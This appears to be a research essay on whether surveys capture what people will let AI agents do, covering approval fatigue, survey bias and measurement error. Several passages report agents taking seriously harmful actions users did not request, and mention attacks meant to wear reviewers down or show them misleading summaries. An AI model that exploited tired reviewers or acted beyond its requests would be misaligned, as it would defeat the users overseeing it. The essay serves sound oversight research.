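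Finally, nothing was at stake on the simulated day. The studies of Swiss votes and German job applications compared survey answers with decisions that had consequences. This experiment compared two kinds of hypothetical decision, so its gap doesn't measure hypothetical bias. People might be stricter with their own bank accounts, or laxer after weeks of requests from an assistant that has never caused trouble.

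### Approvals and rejections in Claude Code

People look much more permissive when they approve an agent's actions in practice. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work. Anthropic sees the contrast as a sign that many users click through permission prompts reflexively.

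Neither percentage proves this. Careful users would approve 97% of commands if 97% were acceptable, and Anthropic itself says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Rejecting a plan also differs from denying a command. A user may reject a plan to improve it while changes are still easy, whereas denying a command can stall work already under way.

A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was being studied.

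Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison, but a modest bias in the design can't explain such a high failure rate among the testers.

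The decline over the session is weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment at random. If it didn't, testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Even early in a session, about 83% missed the command, so tiredness from the preceding prompts can't explain most of the failures.

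The testers may have had little reason to care, because they were working in an environment built for the study and not on their own projects. A tester who noticed a command that would wipe the disk might reasonably have assumed it held nothing of value. Developers with their own code at risk might catch more such commands, but they might also have grown used to approving prompts over months of daily work.

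Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what tasks. Still, some users evidently let through seriously harmful actions they had not explicitly requested.

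### The case that approvals are considered

People can weigh requests one by one. In Yan's approval group, which decided on every action, participants allowed 94% of the actions that the tasks required and 40% of the overreach. Participants who clicked "Allow" without reading would have approved both at the same rate. They also distinguished between kinds of overreach: 88% approved the call to the airport, 35% approved deleting the old timesheet and 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

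A request also includes details that the survey question left out. Someone who answered that an assistant should "Never" buy extras may still be happy to spend $12 on travel insurance. If so, the approval is the better-informed answer, because the earlier one was a guess about cases the person had not yet seen.

Frequent approval can be part of a deliberate strategy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. User interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to check less beforehand and step in more often when something looks wrong.

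Of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. The survey also found that 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A developer who has backups and plans to review the changes may approve an edit in a second without being careless. But that approval shows only that the developer accepts the edit with those safeguards, and the same developer might refuse it without them.

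### The case that they are habit or guesswork

Fewer than half of the same practitioners (47.7%) told Salerno and colleagues that they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their care in such reports, so the true figures may be worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

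*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, which both build agents, consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. An approval obtained through such an attack is not evidence of what the user wants.

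*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows, in a model of a reviewer whose attention runs down with each request, that extra requests can make an agent less safe if fatigue is strong enough. It did not test any people. Yan's results don't show this pattern. The approval group faced the most requests, 18 each, and approved the smallest share of the overreach. But 18 requests in 11 minutes is few compared with the hundreds that a coding agent can generate, so the experiment may have been too short for fatigue to appear.

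People may also read a request carefully and still not understand what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the script run.

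*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it, because the relevant information may lie outside the action itself. Emailing a file to a colleague, for example, may be harmless unless the agent copied salary details into it three steps earlier. Someone who doesn't know about the salary details can consider the email carefully and still approve it by mistake.

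### Which should be the standard?

Whether survey answers should be judged against what people approve depends on what the survey is for. A company that wants to forecast how many requests its users will approve should compare the answers with actual approvals, whatever the users' reasons for approving. If it wants its default permissions to reflect what users want, it can't treat every approval as a preference, because approving a request without reading it isn't evidence of wanting what it allows.

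Habitual approval also distorts levels and effects in a predictable way. Suppose that people approve a share *h* of requests without reading them, and a share *p* of those they do read. The observed approval rate is then

observed rate = h + (1 − h) × p

Suppose that people approve 80% of requests without reading them (*h* = 80%), and that when they do read a request, they approve 60% of deletions they can undo and 20% of those they can't. The observed approval rates are then 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 92% and 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 84%. Compared with these rates, a survey that correctly reported preferences of 60% and 20% would seem to badly underestimate how much people permit and to exaggerate the effect of reversibility fivefold (40 percentage points instead of 8). A researcher who treated the observed rates as people's true preferences would therefore wrongly adjust the survey's results.

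The same formula shows that users who approve 97% of requests could reject far more than 3% if they read them all. If the 86.4% of testers who missed the dangerous command stand for the share of requests approved unread, then 97 = 86.4 + 13.6 × *p*, where *p* is the percentage approved among requests that are read, expressed as a fraction. This makes *p* about 78%, so users would reject about 22% of requests if they read every one. That isn't an estimate for Claude Code's users, because it combines the testers' attention with a different group's decisions and assumes that everyone who reads a dangerous command refuses it.

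Survey answers are not automatically the right standard either. They are somewhat consistent, since the prediction model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* correctly predicted 85.1% of respondents' data-sharing choices. But those choices were also survey answers, and a person can be consistently wrong about what they will want. In Yan's experiment, some people moved from "Never" to "ask" within minutes, before they had seen any requests.

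Developers already use approvals as a benchmark. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) checked whether OpenAI's automated reviewer was too strict by comparing it with requests that staff had approved, though they also warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand. The approvals may be adequate for that check, since its aim was to avoid blocking routine work, but they would be a poor test of whether the reviewer stops what users would want stopped.

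### Evidence that would tell them apart

Planted requests can measure attention directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes inserting known errors into an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them. To improve on the tester study, researchers would do this at random moments while people work on their own projects, so that a decline in how many errors they catch over the session could be attributed to the number of prompts. They would also need to plant some unusual but harmless requests, to distinguish people who judge the danger from those who deny anything unfamiliar. As in the tester study, they would have to change only the text and never run the command.

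Researchers could also vary the facts in genuine requests. If people think before approving, fewer should approve a deletion when the prompt truthfully says that nobody can restore the file. Those who approve out of habit will click the same button either way. People who don't understand the command should decide differently once the prompt explains its effects in plain language. As a further check, researchers could change only the layout, since a considered decision should not depend on where the buttons are.

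Questioning people shortly after they approve something, before they learn how it turned out, would help show whether they considered it. If they can't say what they approved, they probably didn't. An approval that they can describe and would give again deserves more weight than their earlier survey answer. Reading time alone is a weaker sign of consideration, because an experienced developer can recognise a safe command almost instantly.

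Yan collected something close to this at the end of the simulated day, when participants judged the actions that had run, but doesn't report their answers. If people were fine with most of the 24 actions they had once ruled out, that would suggest the survey question didn't capture their preferences, whereas the approvals would look like mistakes if they marked most of them "Not what I wanted". But people may defend a choice they have just made, particularly when the timesheet is imaginary and has no real consequences.

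## Do respondents give the answer that looks responsible?

Respondents may give the answer that looks responsible, and vignettes only partly prevent this. Experiments on other topics suggest that people are sometimes more candid about a sensitive feature when several features vary at once, but the results are mixed. In surveys about AI agents, it also isn't obvious which answer looks good, because some respondents may think that insisting on approval seems prudent while others may feel that granting autonomy shows competence.

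### Why several features might give cover

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines social desirability bias as the systematic gap between a person's true attitude and the answer they give when they expect someone to judge it against a social norm. It identifies three motives. People may fear losing something material, such as a benefit, worry about what others will think, or want to protect their self-image. Protecting self-image can distort answers even when people are certain that a survey is anonymous.

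The bias can be very large when people report their own misconduct. In one Ugandan study that Bursztyn and colleagues review, 85% of the businesses that had evaded tax did not admit it. Vignettes describe imaginary cases, and the sensitive feature is only one of several. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* gives the example of respondents with sexist attitudes, who may be unwilling to say that they prefer male immigrants but comfortable choosing a profile that happens to describe a man. The profile's other features could also explain the choice, so no single answer reveals their attitudes.

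This protection works less well for agent permissions. A sexist preference becomes visible only when someone compares several answers, but a single answer that lets an agent delete the only copy of a file can look careless. The vignette's other features still offer some excuse, since a respondent who allows a booking they can't cancel can tell themselves that it costs only $20. But a respondent's permissiveness is easier to see than their reasons, so the vignette format probably protects estimates of how each feature affects answers more than estimates of how permissive people are overall.

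### What the tests found

Early tests compared vignettes with direct questions. When asked directly in a German study of fair pay, 89% of highly educated respondents and 78% of less educated ones said that gender should not affect earnings. This difference disappeared in the vignettes, which suggests that the highly educated had been hiding their views. But the two formats also differ in length, difficulty and how much attention they draw to gender, and any of these could change the answers.

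Walzenbach (2019), in *Hiding Sensitive Topics by Design?*, used the same vignette format for all respondents. In a 2014 survey in the German city of Konstanz, 1,201 people each rated the fairness of childcare fees for five families on an 11-point scale. The families differed in income, employment and other features, and were Christian, Muslim or not religious. For 588 respondents, religion varied across the vignettes. The other 613 saw only one religious category, so they had less reason to notice religion, and no one could tell from their answers whether they treated religions differently.

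Respondents thought that religious families should pay more when religion stayed the same across the vignettes each person saw, but religion made no significant difference when it varied. Ratings for Muslim families were 0.39 points closer to "unfairly low" than ratings for non-religious families when religion stayed the same, and 0.07 points closer when it varied. The gap between the two designs narrowly missed conventional significance (p = 0.078) and came mostly from respondents who had no religion themselves.

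Walzenbach interprets the more discriminatory answers as the more honest ones. This is plausible but not certain, since non-religious respondents may simply have felt that public childcare should serve non-religious families first. The only earlier comparison of the two designs, in the German pay study, found the opposite pattern. Respondents favoured lower pay for women only when gender varied between their vignettes, though again the difference between the designs was not significant. Verneuer-Emre and colleagues describe research on vignettes, including their susceptibility to this bias, as partly inconclusive.

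In *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2021) separated the effect of honesty on people's answers from the effect of attention. In their first study, people rated pairs of athletic shoes from 1 to 7. The sensitive feature was whether the shoes used eco-friendly materials, and the comparison feature was gel cushioning, which carries no moral weight. Some respondents saw pairs that differed in many features, while others saw pairs that differed only in materials or only in cushioning, which made that feature impossible to miss.

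The supplementary materials to *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?* show why the cushioning was needed. The figures below come from respondents whose earlier answers suggested they were not prone to social desirability bias.

| Feature | Effect when only it differed | Effect when many features differed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-friendly materials | 1.47 points | 0.48 points | 0.99 points |
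| Gel cushioning | 1.27 points | 0.40 points | 0.87 points |

Adding the other features reduced the effect of the environmental feature by 0.99 points, but it reduced the effect of cushioning (second row) almost as much. People have no reason to misreport their views on cushioning to look responsible, so the whole 0.99-point drop can't be attributed to more honest answers about the environment. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, as one would expect among people who weren't prone to the bias.

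Among those who were, the effect of eco-friendly materials shrank by more than attention could explain. A second study, about congressional candidates accused of sexual harassment, gave a similar result. Horiuchi and colleagues estimate that varying all the features reduced the bias by about two thirds of the sensitive feature's effect. They call the results exploratory and warn that the estimates depend somewhat on the statistical model. The method also assumes that extra attention strengthens the effects of sensitive and ordinary features equally.

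Hiding the sensitive feature may not always matter. In *Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments*, Dahl randomly assigned 7,059 people to designs that made sensitive features of political candidates more or less noticeable. Another version of the paper compared six designs. Respondents' awareness changed substantially, but Dahl detected no effect on their answers. In the German hiring study, the survey hid ethnicity among many other details and still failed to detect the discrimination, even among employers who seemed least inclined to present themselves favourably.

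### Guessing what the researcher wants

A demand effect occurs when respondents guess the researcher's hypothesis and try to confirm it with their answers. This differs from giving the socially approved answer, and the two can conflict. A respondent might assume that a company selling agents hopes to hear "allow", but think that "ask" looks more responsible.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether respondents answer differently when they know the hypothesis. Across five surveys with more than 12,000 people, they repeated experiments on subjects such as welfare, war and the choice of news outlets. They told a random part of each sample what the researchers expected to find. In one survey, some people heard that the researchers expected a positive effect, and others a negative one.

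About a third of respondents who received no hint about the hypothesis could pick it from a list. Telling respondents the hypothesis raised that share by 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys, but it did not make the experimental effects larger. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people an extra $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people complete small tasks for pay, the bonus increased one effect by 14 points and another by about 5. It had no detectable influence in two samples from a commercial survey company.

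One explanation, which Mummolo and Peterson suggest themselves, is that many respondents weren't paying enough attention to go along with the hypothesis, since many could not identify it minutes after reading it. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses the same objection. Inattention would protect a permission survey from demand effects, but it would also weaken the estimated effect of every factor. A survey that held people's attention better might be more prone to demand effects.

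Mummolo and Peterson measured whether the difference between answers to two versions of a scenario changed when people knew the hypothesis. If that knowledge had made everyone equally more cautious about both versions, the difference would have stayed the same. Their results are therefore reassuring about the effect of reversibility on permission, but not about the overall share of people who choose "allow".

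A researcher can check the share who choose "allow" by deliberately telling respondents which answer is expected, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) proposed in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. In a permission survey, one random group could read that the researchers expect most people to choose "allow", and another that they expect most to choose "ask". If 58% of the first group and 52% of the second choose "allow", the share without any pressure to please the researchers probably lies between those figures, provided that any such pressure respondents normally feel is weaker than the pressure these statements create. A recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that these effects have limited potential impact and that good design is usually enough to deal with them.

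### Which answer looks good for an agent?

The tests above used features for which the socially approved answer is fairly clear. Few people would expect praise for religious discrimination or for overlooking sexual harassment. The approved answer is less settled for questions about AI agents, and what follows is inference.

Bursztyn and colleagues define the relevant norm as the answer that a respondent believes typical members of their reference group think one should give. An office worker who handles confidential files may believe that colleagues would disapprove of an unsupervised agent. A developer whose friends run several agents at once may feel that asking to approve every edit looks timid or inexperienced. If an employer runs the survey, staff may also give the answer that matches company policy to avoid material consequences.

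If the pressure differs between groups, a survey can get the average right but the difference between groups wrong. Suppose 65% of both office workers and developers would really allow an action, but office workers understate this by 15 points and developers overstate it by 15. The survey then shows 50% and 80%. With equal numbers in each group, the average is still 65%, but a company might give the two groups different defaults because of a 30-point difference that doesn't exist.

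Existing data give only hints about the direction. A fifth of the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they approve requests by default, so at least some were willing to admit something many would consider careless. In Yan's experiment, some approvals contradicted earlier "Never" answers. Respondents may have chosen "Never" because it seemed responsible, but the change in wording could also explain the contradiction.

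Researchers could measure the norm directly by asking a separate group what they think of someone who chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each vignette. If raters consider "ask" more responsible only when an action can't be undone, answers about those actions are the most likely to be distorted. Researchers could also vary the social pressure. In their study of candidates, Horiuchi and colleagues told a random half of respondents that they might be invited to a face-to-face interview. If the same message made office workers more cautious about agents and developers more permissive, that would show that the two groups feel pressure in opposite directions. Comparing the two halves would not reveal distortions that serve only a person's self-image, because those would be present in both.

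### A uniform shift and a selective one

How much the bias matters depends on whether it affects answers about all actions or only some. In an invented example, 80% of people would really let an agent take a reversible action and 50% would let it take an irreversible one.

| | Reversible | Irreversible | Effect of reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approval | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Both answers fall by 15 points | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
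| Only the irreversible answer falls by 15 points | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Only the irreversible answer rises by 15 points | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

If the bias shifts every answer equally, the measured effect doesn't change, as in the file-deletion example. If it lowers only the answers about irreversible actions, the survey overstates the effect by half. If people wanted to seem comfortable with automation and exaggerated most where others would hesitate, the measured effect could be half the true one, as in the last row.

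Pressure to look responsible would lower approval of both kinds of action by the same number of percentage points only if it were stronger for irreversible actions, which fewer people would allow to begin with. If true approval is 80% for reversible actions and 50% for irreversible ones, a 15-point drop in both preserves the 30-point effect. It requires about 19% of the people who would allow reversible actions to give a more cautious answer, but 30% of those who would allow irreversible ones. If 19% changed their answers in both cases, the survey would show 65% and about 41%, an effect of 24 points.

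The bias also makes predictions about individuals less accurate, even when the estimated effect is correct. In the second row, 15% of respondents appear to want approval for both kinds of action but would actually let the agent proceed without it. A product that set their permissions from these answers would interrupt them unnecessarily, and they could not be distinguished by their answers from people who do want to be asked.

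### Privacy questions and warnings before the vignettes

Material at the start of a survey can influence later answers by bringing certain considerations to mind, an effect called priming. Participants in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, for instance, learned that an agent's tools might be malicious or compromised. Such a warning might remind people of something they care about, but it might also make them more cautious than they would be on an ordinary working day.

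A researcher can measure this influence by randomising whether respondents see the privacy questions and the warning before the vignettes. A quarter would see both, a quarter only the questions, a quarter only the warning and a quarter neither. Those not asked the questions first would answer them at the end. In the booking survey, 300 people would see the warning and 300 would not. The margin of error for the warning's influence on the overall level would be about 5 points either way, so the survey could detect a 15-point shift but not a 3-point one.

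The pattern across vignettes would help explain any shift. Suppose the warning says that websites may collect more data than they need. If it reduces permission mainly when the booking form contains medical details, people are probably applying it to the risk it describes. If it reduces permission just as much when the form contains only a name and an email address, it has probably made them more cautious overall. The margin for this comparison would also be about 5 points.

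Neither pattern shows which group's answers better represent what people want in daily use. To find out, the researcher could have everyone supervise an agent a week or two later, without a warning. If their decisions are closer to the unwarned group's answers, the warning created caution that did not last. But if people in both groups later regret approving requests for medical details, the warning may have revealed a real concern that they forget when they are busy. If the product's permission prompts carry the same warning, the survey version that includes it is more realistic.

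### Can indirect methods remove the bias?

One remedy is to show each person a single vignette, so they can't see which feature varies. This could hide the researcher's interest in reversibility, but respondents would still know that "ask" sounds careful when an agent is about to delete something for good. It also makes the estimates less precise. In the booking survey, the margin of error for the effect of reversibility rises from 2.4 to 8.0 points if each of the 600 people answers one vignette instead of eight. Walzenbach's compromise is to keep only the sensitive factor constant for each person and vary the rest. With eight vignettes per person, that would give a margin of about 5 points.

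The benefit may not justify even this drawback. According to *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, an influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed the worry that repeated questions distort effects. But that study relied on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. A sensible test would be to randomly assign part of the sample to Walzenbach's design and see whether the effect of reversibility changes.

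Surveys can also ask about other people, with questions such as "Would most people you know let an agent do this?" Respondents can then describe permissive behaviour without admitting to it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this kind of wording when people are protecting their self-image, which is probably the main motive in an anonymous survey about agents. Lehrer, Juhl and Gschwend (2019) propose a related technique in *The Wisdom of Crowds Design for Sensitive Survey Questions*. They tested it on the vote share of a right-wing populist party and argue that it avoids the usual loss of precision. For agents, though, respondents may have little idea what their friends permit. They may also believe that other people are more reckless than they are, in which case correcting their answers upwards would replace one bias with another.

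List experiments hide most individual answers. One random half of the sample reads three harmless statements, such as "I have changed my phone's ringtone this year", and reports only how many are true. The other half does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have approved an agent's request without reading it". If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, an estimated 40% of people have approved a request unread. The only people who reveal that they have done so are the few who report that all four statements are true.

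The list method is much less precise than a direct question. Suppose each harmless statement is true of half the respondents, independently of the others, and the sensitive one is true of about half as well. With 600 people, the margin of error is about 15 points, compared with 4 for a direct question. To match the direct question, the researcher would need 8,400 people, 14 times as many. Measuring the effect of reversibility would require separate lists for reversible and irreversible actions. The method also can't predict individual decisions, because it hides most people's answers.

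List experiments also don't reliably produce more accurate answers. Bursztyn and colleagues report that their results sometimes don't match records, either because the format confuses people or because the secrecy makes the topic seem more sensitive. They recommend the method mainly for respondents who worry about what others will think. Someone who says "ask" because they like to think of themselves as careful has no reason to answer differently when the method hides their answer from the researcher.

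## How much do wording, order and answer options change the result?

When vignettes are short and simple, the order of the features and the layout seem to matter little, but in long ones they can change the estimated effects. Random errors are harder to avoid. In experiments that measured them, almost a quarter of answers changed when people saw the same choice again a few minutes later. In permission surveys, the answer "ask" is also hard to interpret, because people can choose it for quite different reasons.

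### How much people can read and judge

In *The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples* (2011), Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues asked 1,634 adults in Germany whether the pay of fictitious employees was fair. Each person judged 10, 20 or 30 vignettes with five, eight or 12 factors. The median time was under ten minutes even for the longest version. They measured inconsistency as the variation in ratings that the factors did not explain. Among people who judged 30 vignettes, inconsistency was higher with 12 factors than with five, and higher among the less educated. With 10 or 20 vignettes, the number of factors made no significant difference.

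The measure covered only the five factors that all versions shared, so someone who consistently weighed the other seven would have looked inconsistent. This flaw can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have raised the figure for 12 factors in the shorter versions.

In the 30-vignette version, answers became more consistent up to about the 12th vignette, as people learned the task, then less consistent until about the 23rd, probably from fatigue. Consistency improved again towards the end. Paired choices seem similarly robust to long surveys. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports only a limited increase in satisficing (doing just enough to give an acceptable answer) among people who made up to 30 choices.

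Learning and fatigue mainly make individuals' answers harder to predict, because people answer less reliably at the start and end of a survey than in the middle. They also distort the estimated effects of the factors if everyone sees the vignettes in the same order. For example, if the bookings that can't be cancelled always come last, the effect of irreversibility can't be separated from the effect of fatigue. Random order prevents this, and one or two practice vignettes let people do some of their learning before the survey proper. The invented booking survey, with eight vignettes and five factors, is well below the point where Sauer and colleagues found problems.

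Too many factors can also hide an effect. According to *Using eye tracking to understand decision making in conjoint experiments*, people shown more features concentrate on the important ones and ignore others, although their choices stay fairly stable. If a factor has a small effect in a vignette with many factors, it may therefore be because many respondents skipped the sentence describing it.

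### The order of the features

*First equals most important?* (Auspurg and Jäckle, 2012) tested whether the order of features within a vignette affects people's judgments. About 280 students at German universities each judged how fair the pay of 20 fictitious employees was, with the employees' features listed in one of two orders. Half the students saw eight features per employee and half saw 12. About half of each group were also asked, whenever they rated the pay unfair, what amount would be fair.

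The order of the features made no detectable difference when there were eight features and students answered one question. When they answered two questions, the effect of order was barely significant (p = 0.049). With 12 features, order significantly changed the effects of age, experience and length of service. For example, students judged a given salary slightly more excessive for long-serving employees in one order and slightly less excessive in the other. Being first did not make a feature more important, and the three features whose effects changed were all in middle positions.

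Chance could explain the most striking difference between the two orders. The answers implied that men should fairly earn 7.2% more than women in one order and only 0.7% more in the other, but the effect of gender on the ratings did not differ significantly between the orders (p = 0.32).

In the 12-feature version, the order of the features had the most effect on the answers of students with weak attitudes or little knowledge of actual pay. Many people have had little reason to form a view on what an AI agent should be allowed to do, so order could affect a permission survey more than one about pay. Auspurg and Jäckle presented their vignettes as tables, and running text might produce a different result.

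Order mainly distorts the estimated effects of the vignette's attributes. Researchers often randomise it, but this only averages the distortion. The estimated effect of length of service was +0.21 on the 11-point scale with one order and −0.31 with the other, and the average of −0.05 describes neither group. It is better to keep the vignette short and ask one question about it, then randomise the order between respondents and check whether the main effects agree across orders.

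Layout seems to matter less. In *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020) found no difference between text and table vignettes in 7,895 ratings, though open-ended number questions caused more problems than rating scales. A replication in the journal issue edited by Verneuer-Emre and colleagues favoured tables for conjoint designs. Another study in that issue, on fear of crime, compared written vignettes with photos and found that the format changed only how much the setting, such as darkness, affected answers. Showing a mock-up of the agent's prompt in a permission survey might similarly change the effect of whatever the mock-up makes visible, such as a red warning.

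### Vignettes that make no sense

The evidence on implausible combinations conflicts. In *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design*, Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009) found that implausible cases led respondents to consider fewer factors. The factors' effects shrank, but the answers remained as consistent as before, so a consistency check would not have revealed the problem.

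In *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, Bansak and Jenke (2025) concluded that odd combinations of attributes, such as a doctor who had never studied beyond an undergraduate degree, were unlikely to change a study's main findings. They tracked the eye movements of 147 people who made 60 choices between political candidates and 60 between immigrants, and found that odd combinations had only small and inconsistent effects on where people looked.

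These participants were probably more attentive than most. They received $20 and sat in front of an eye tracker, and about two thirds were students. Online respondents may stop trying when they see an absurd vignette. Bansak and Jenke also infer that people mostly weigh features one at a time, which would explain why odd combinations did not bother these participants. If people do the same in permission surveys, they may judge cancellation and price separately even where the combination should matter, and the survey would understate the interaction between the two.

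Implausible vignettes mainly risk distorting the estimated effects. Before collecting data, the researcher can reword or remove the impossible ones and mark the unusual ones. In the booking survey, the obvious candidates are the eight vignettes about free places that can't be cancelled. If the effect of reversibility at $20 and $200 is the same for respondents who happened to see several of these early on as for those who saw none, the odd vignettes probably had little effect on the other answers.

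### Attention to whatever varies

A respondent who judges eight bookings, four of which they can't cancel, soon notices that the cancellation terms vary and may conclude that the terms are supposed to matter. A user who comes across one such booking in a working week doesn't get that hint.

In the shoe experiment by Horiuchi and colleagues, cushioning had about three times as much effect when it was the only feature that differed, which suggests how strongly a contrast can draw attention. Researchers can reduce this contrast with the design Walzenbach tested, which keeps a factor constant across the vignettes each person sees.

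Induced attention mainly distorts the estimated effects, usually by exaggerating them. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest comparing first and later answers, which is a useful check because people read the first vignette before they can know what will vary. The booking survey is too small to do this well. Its 600 first answers give a margin of error of 8 points, and reducing that to 4 points would take 2,400 people. The check also cannot show how many users would overlook the terms on a real booking page.

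### Random errors in the answers

People misread a sentence, click the wrong button or settle a close decision differently from one minute to the next. Suppose each respondent has a true answer, either "allow" or "don't allow", and gives the opposite one with probability *t*. If a share *p* would truly allow the action, the survey shows

p_observed = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)t

If a fraction *t* of people on each side give the opposite of their true answer, the survey understates differences in approval. With *t* = 0.2, true approval of 95% appears as 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. The first term counts people who would allow the action and say so, and the second counts people who wouldn't but say they would. True approval of 65% appears as 59%. The difference between them shrinks from 30 points to 18, because the error multiplies every difference by 1 − 2*t*, here 0.6.

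Random error therefore pulls every percentage towards 50%, so a survey makes popular actions look more controversial than they are and unpopular ones look more acceptable. The error does the most damage when the survey is used to predict what individuals would allow. In the example, 23% of respondents appear to refuse an action that 95% would allow, and 19 of those 23 points come from people who would allow it but gave the wrong answer. A product that treated each refusal as real would be wrong about more than four in five of these users.

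Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured this error by repeating a question. They reran eight published political science experiments with new US respondents. Each person made five choices between two profiles, such as candidates or housing developments, and then saw the first pair again with the left and right columns swapped. Excluding people who had failed an attention check, an average of 77% chose the same profile both times, ranging from 73% to 81% across the eight experiments. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the researchers' surveys reported noticing the repetition.

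Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = (1 − t)² + t², which gives t = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 75% agreement, *t* is about 0.15. This is less than the 25% who changed their answer, because a change requires only one of the two answers to be wrong. The researcher can then correct the results:

corrected level = (observed level − t) / (1 − 2t)

corrected effect = observed effect / (1 − 2t)

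If the booking survey had used this kind of choice and repeated one for each of its 600 respondents, an agreement rate of 77% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. *t* would then lie between roughly 0.11 and 0.16, and using it to correct an observed effect of 18 points would give 23 to 26 points. This range does not include the uncertainty in the 18-point estimate itself.

The correction assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, unrelated to people's true preferences, and independent between the two answers. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the two answers will agree too often and the correction will be too small. Clayton and colleagues found no sign that reliability depended systematically on the content of the profiles, but it was often lower among younger, male and non-white respondents.

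Such differences can create false gaps between groups. Suppose 80% of both developers and office workers would really allow an action, but *t* is 0.1 for developers and 0.2 for office workers. The survey would show 74% and 68%. In an example from Clayton and colleagues, men and women appeared to differ by 4 points in their views of immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorisation. After correction, the difference was half a point and no longer significant. In more than 4,000 comparisons between groups, correction increased the difference in about 82% of cases, reduced it in about 12% and reversed it in about 5%. Anyone planning separate defaults for different groups should therefore estimate the error in each group.

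Better questions may not make answers much more stable. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) drew on 59 surveys and estimated that about 25% of people typically change their answer. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate* (2026) reports that in a later version of the study, neither better wording nor stricter filtering of respondents reduced that share meaningfully. However, when Clayton and colleagues asked three ordinary political questions twice, about a week apart, 87% to 97% of answers matched, compared with 80% for conjoint choices. People who already have a firm opinion probably repeat it more reliably.

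*Being Careful with Conjoints* proposes checking attention with questions about the profiles, which can identify respondents who don't read them. These checks don't replace the repeated question, because attentive people also make errors.

Correcting for random error leaves the effect of induced attention in place. Suppose the cancellation terms change real decisions by 20 points, the survey's emphasis doubles this to 40, and random error with *t* = 0.15 reduces it to 28. The correction restores 40, which is further from the real effect of 20 than the uncorrected 28. It recovers how people would have answered the survey without slips, but the survey question may differ from the one they face at work.

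The published correction also covers only a choice between two answers. Clayton and colleagues expect errors to be worse in other formats. With "allow", "ask" and "never", six errors are possible, and each may have a different probability. Asking twice doesn't provide enough information to estimate them all, so the researcher would need to ask a third time or make further assumptions.

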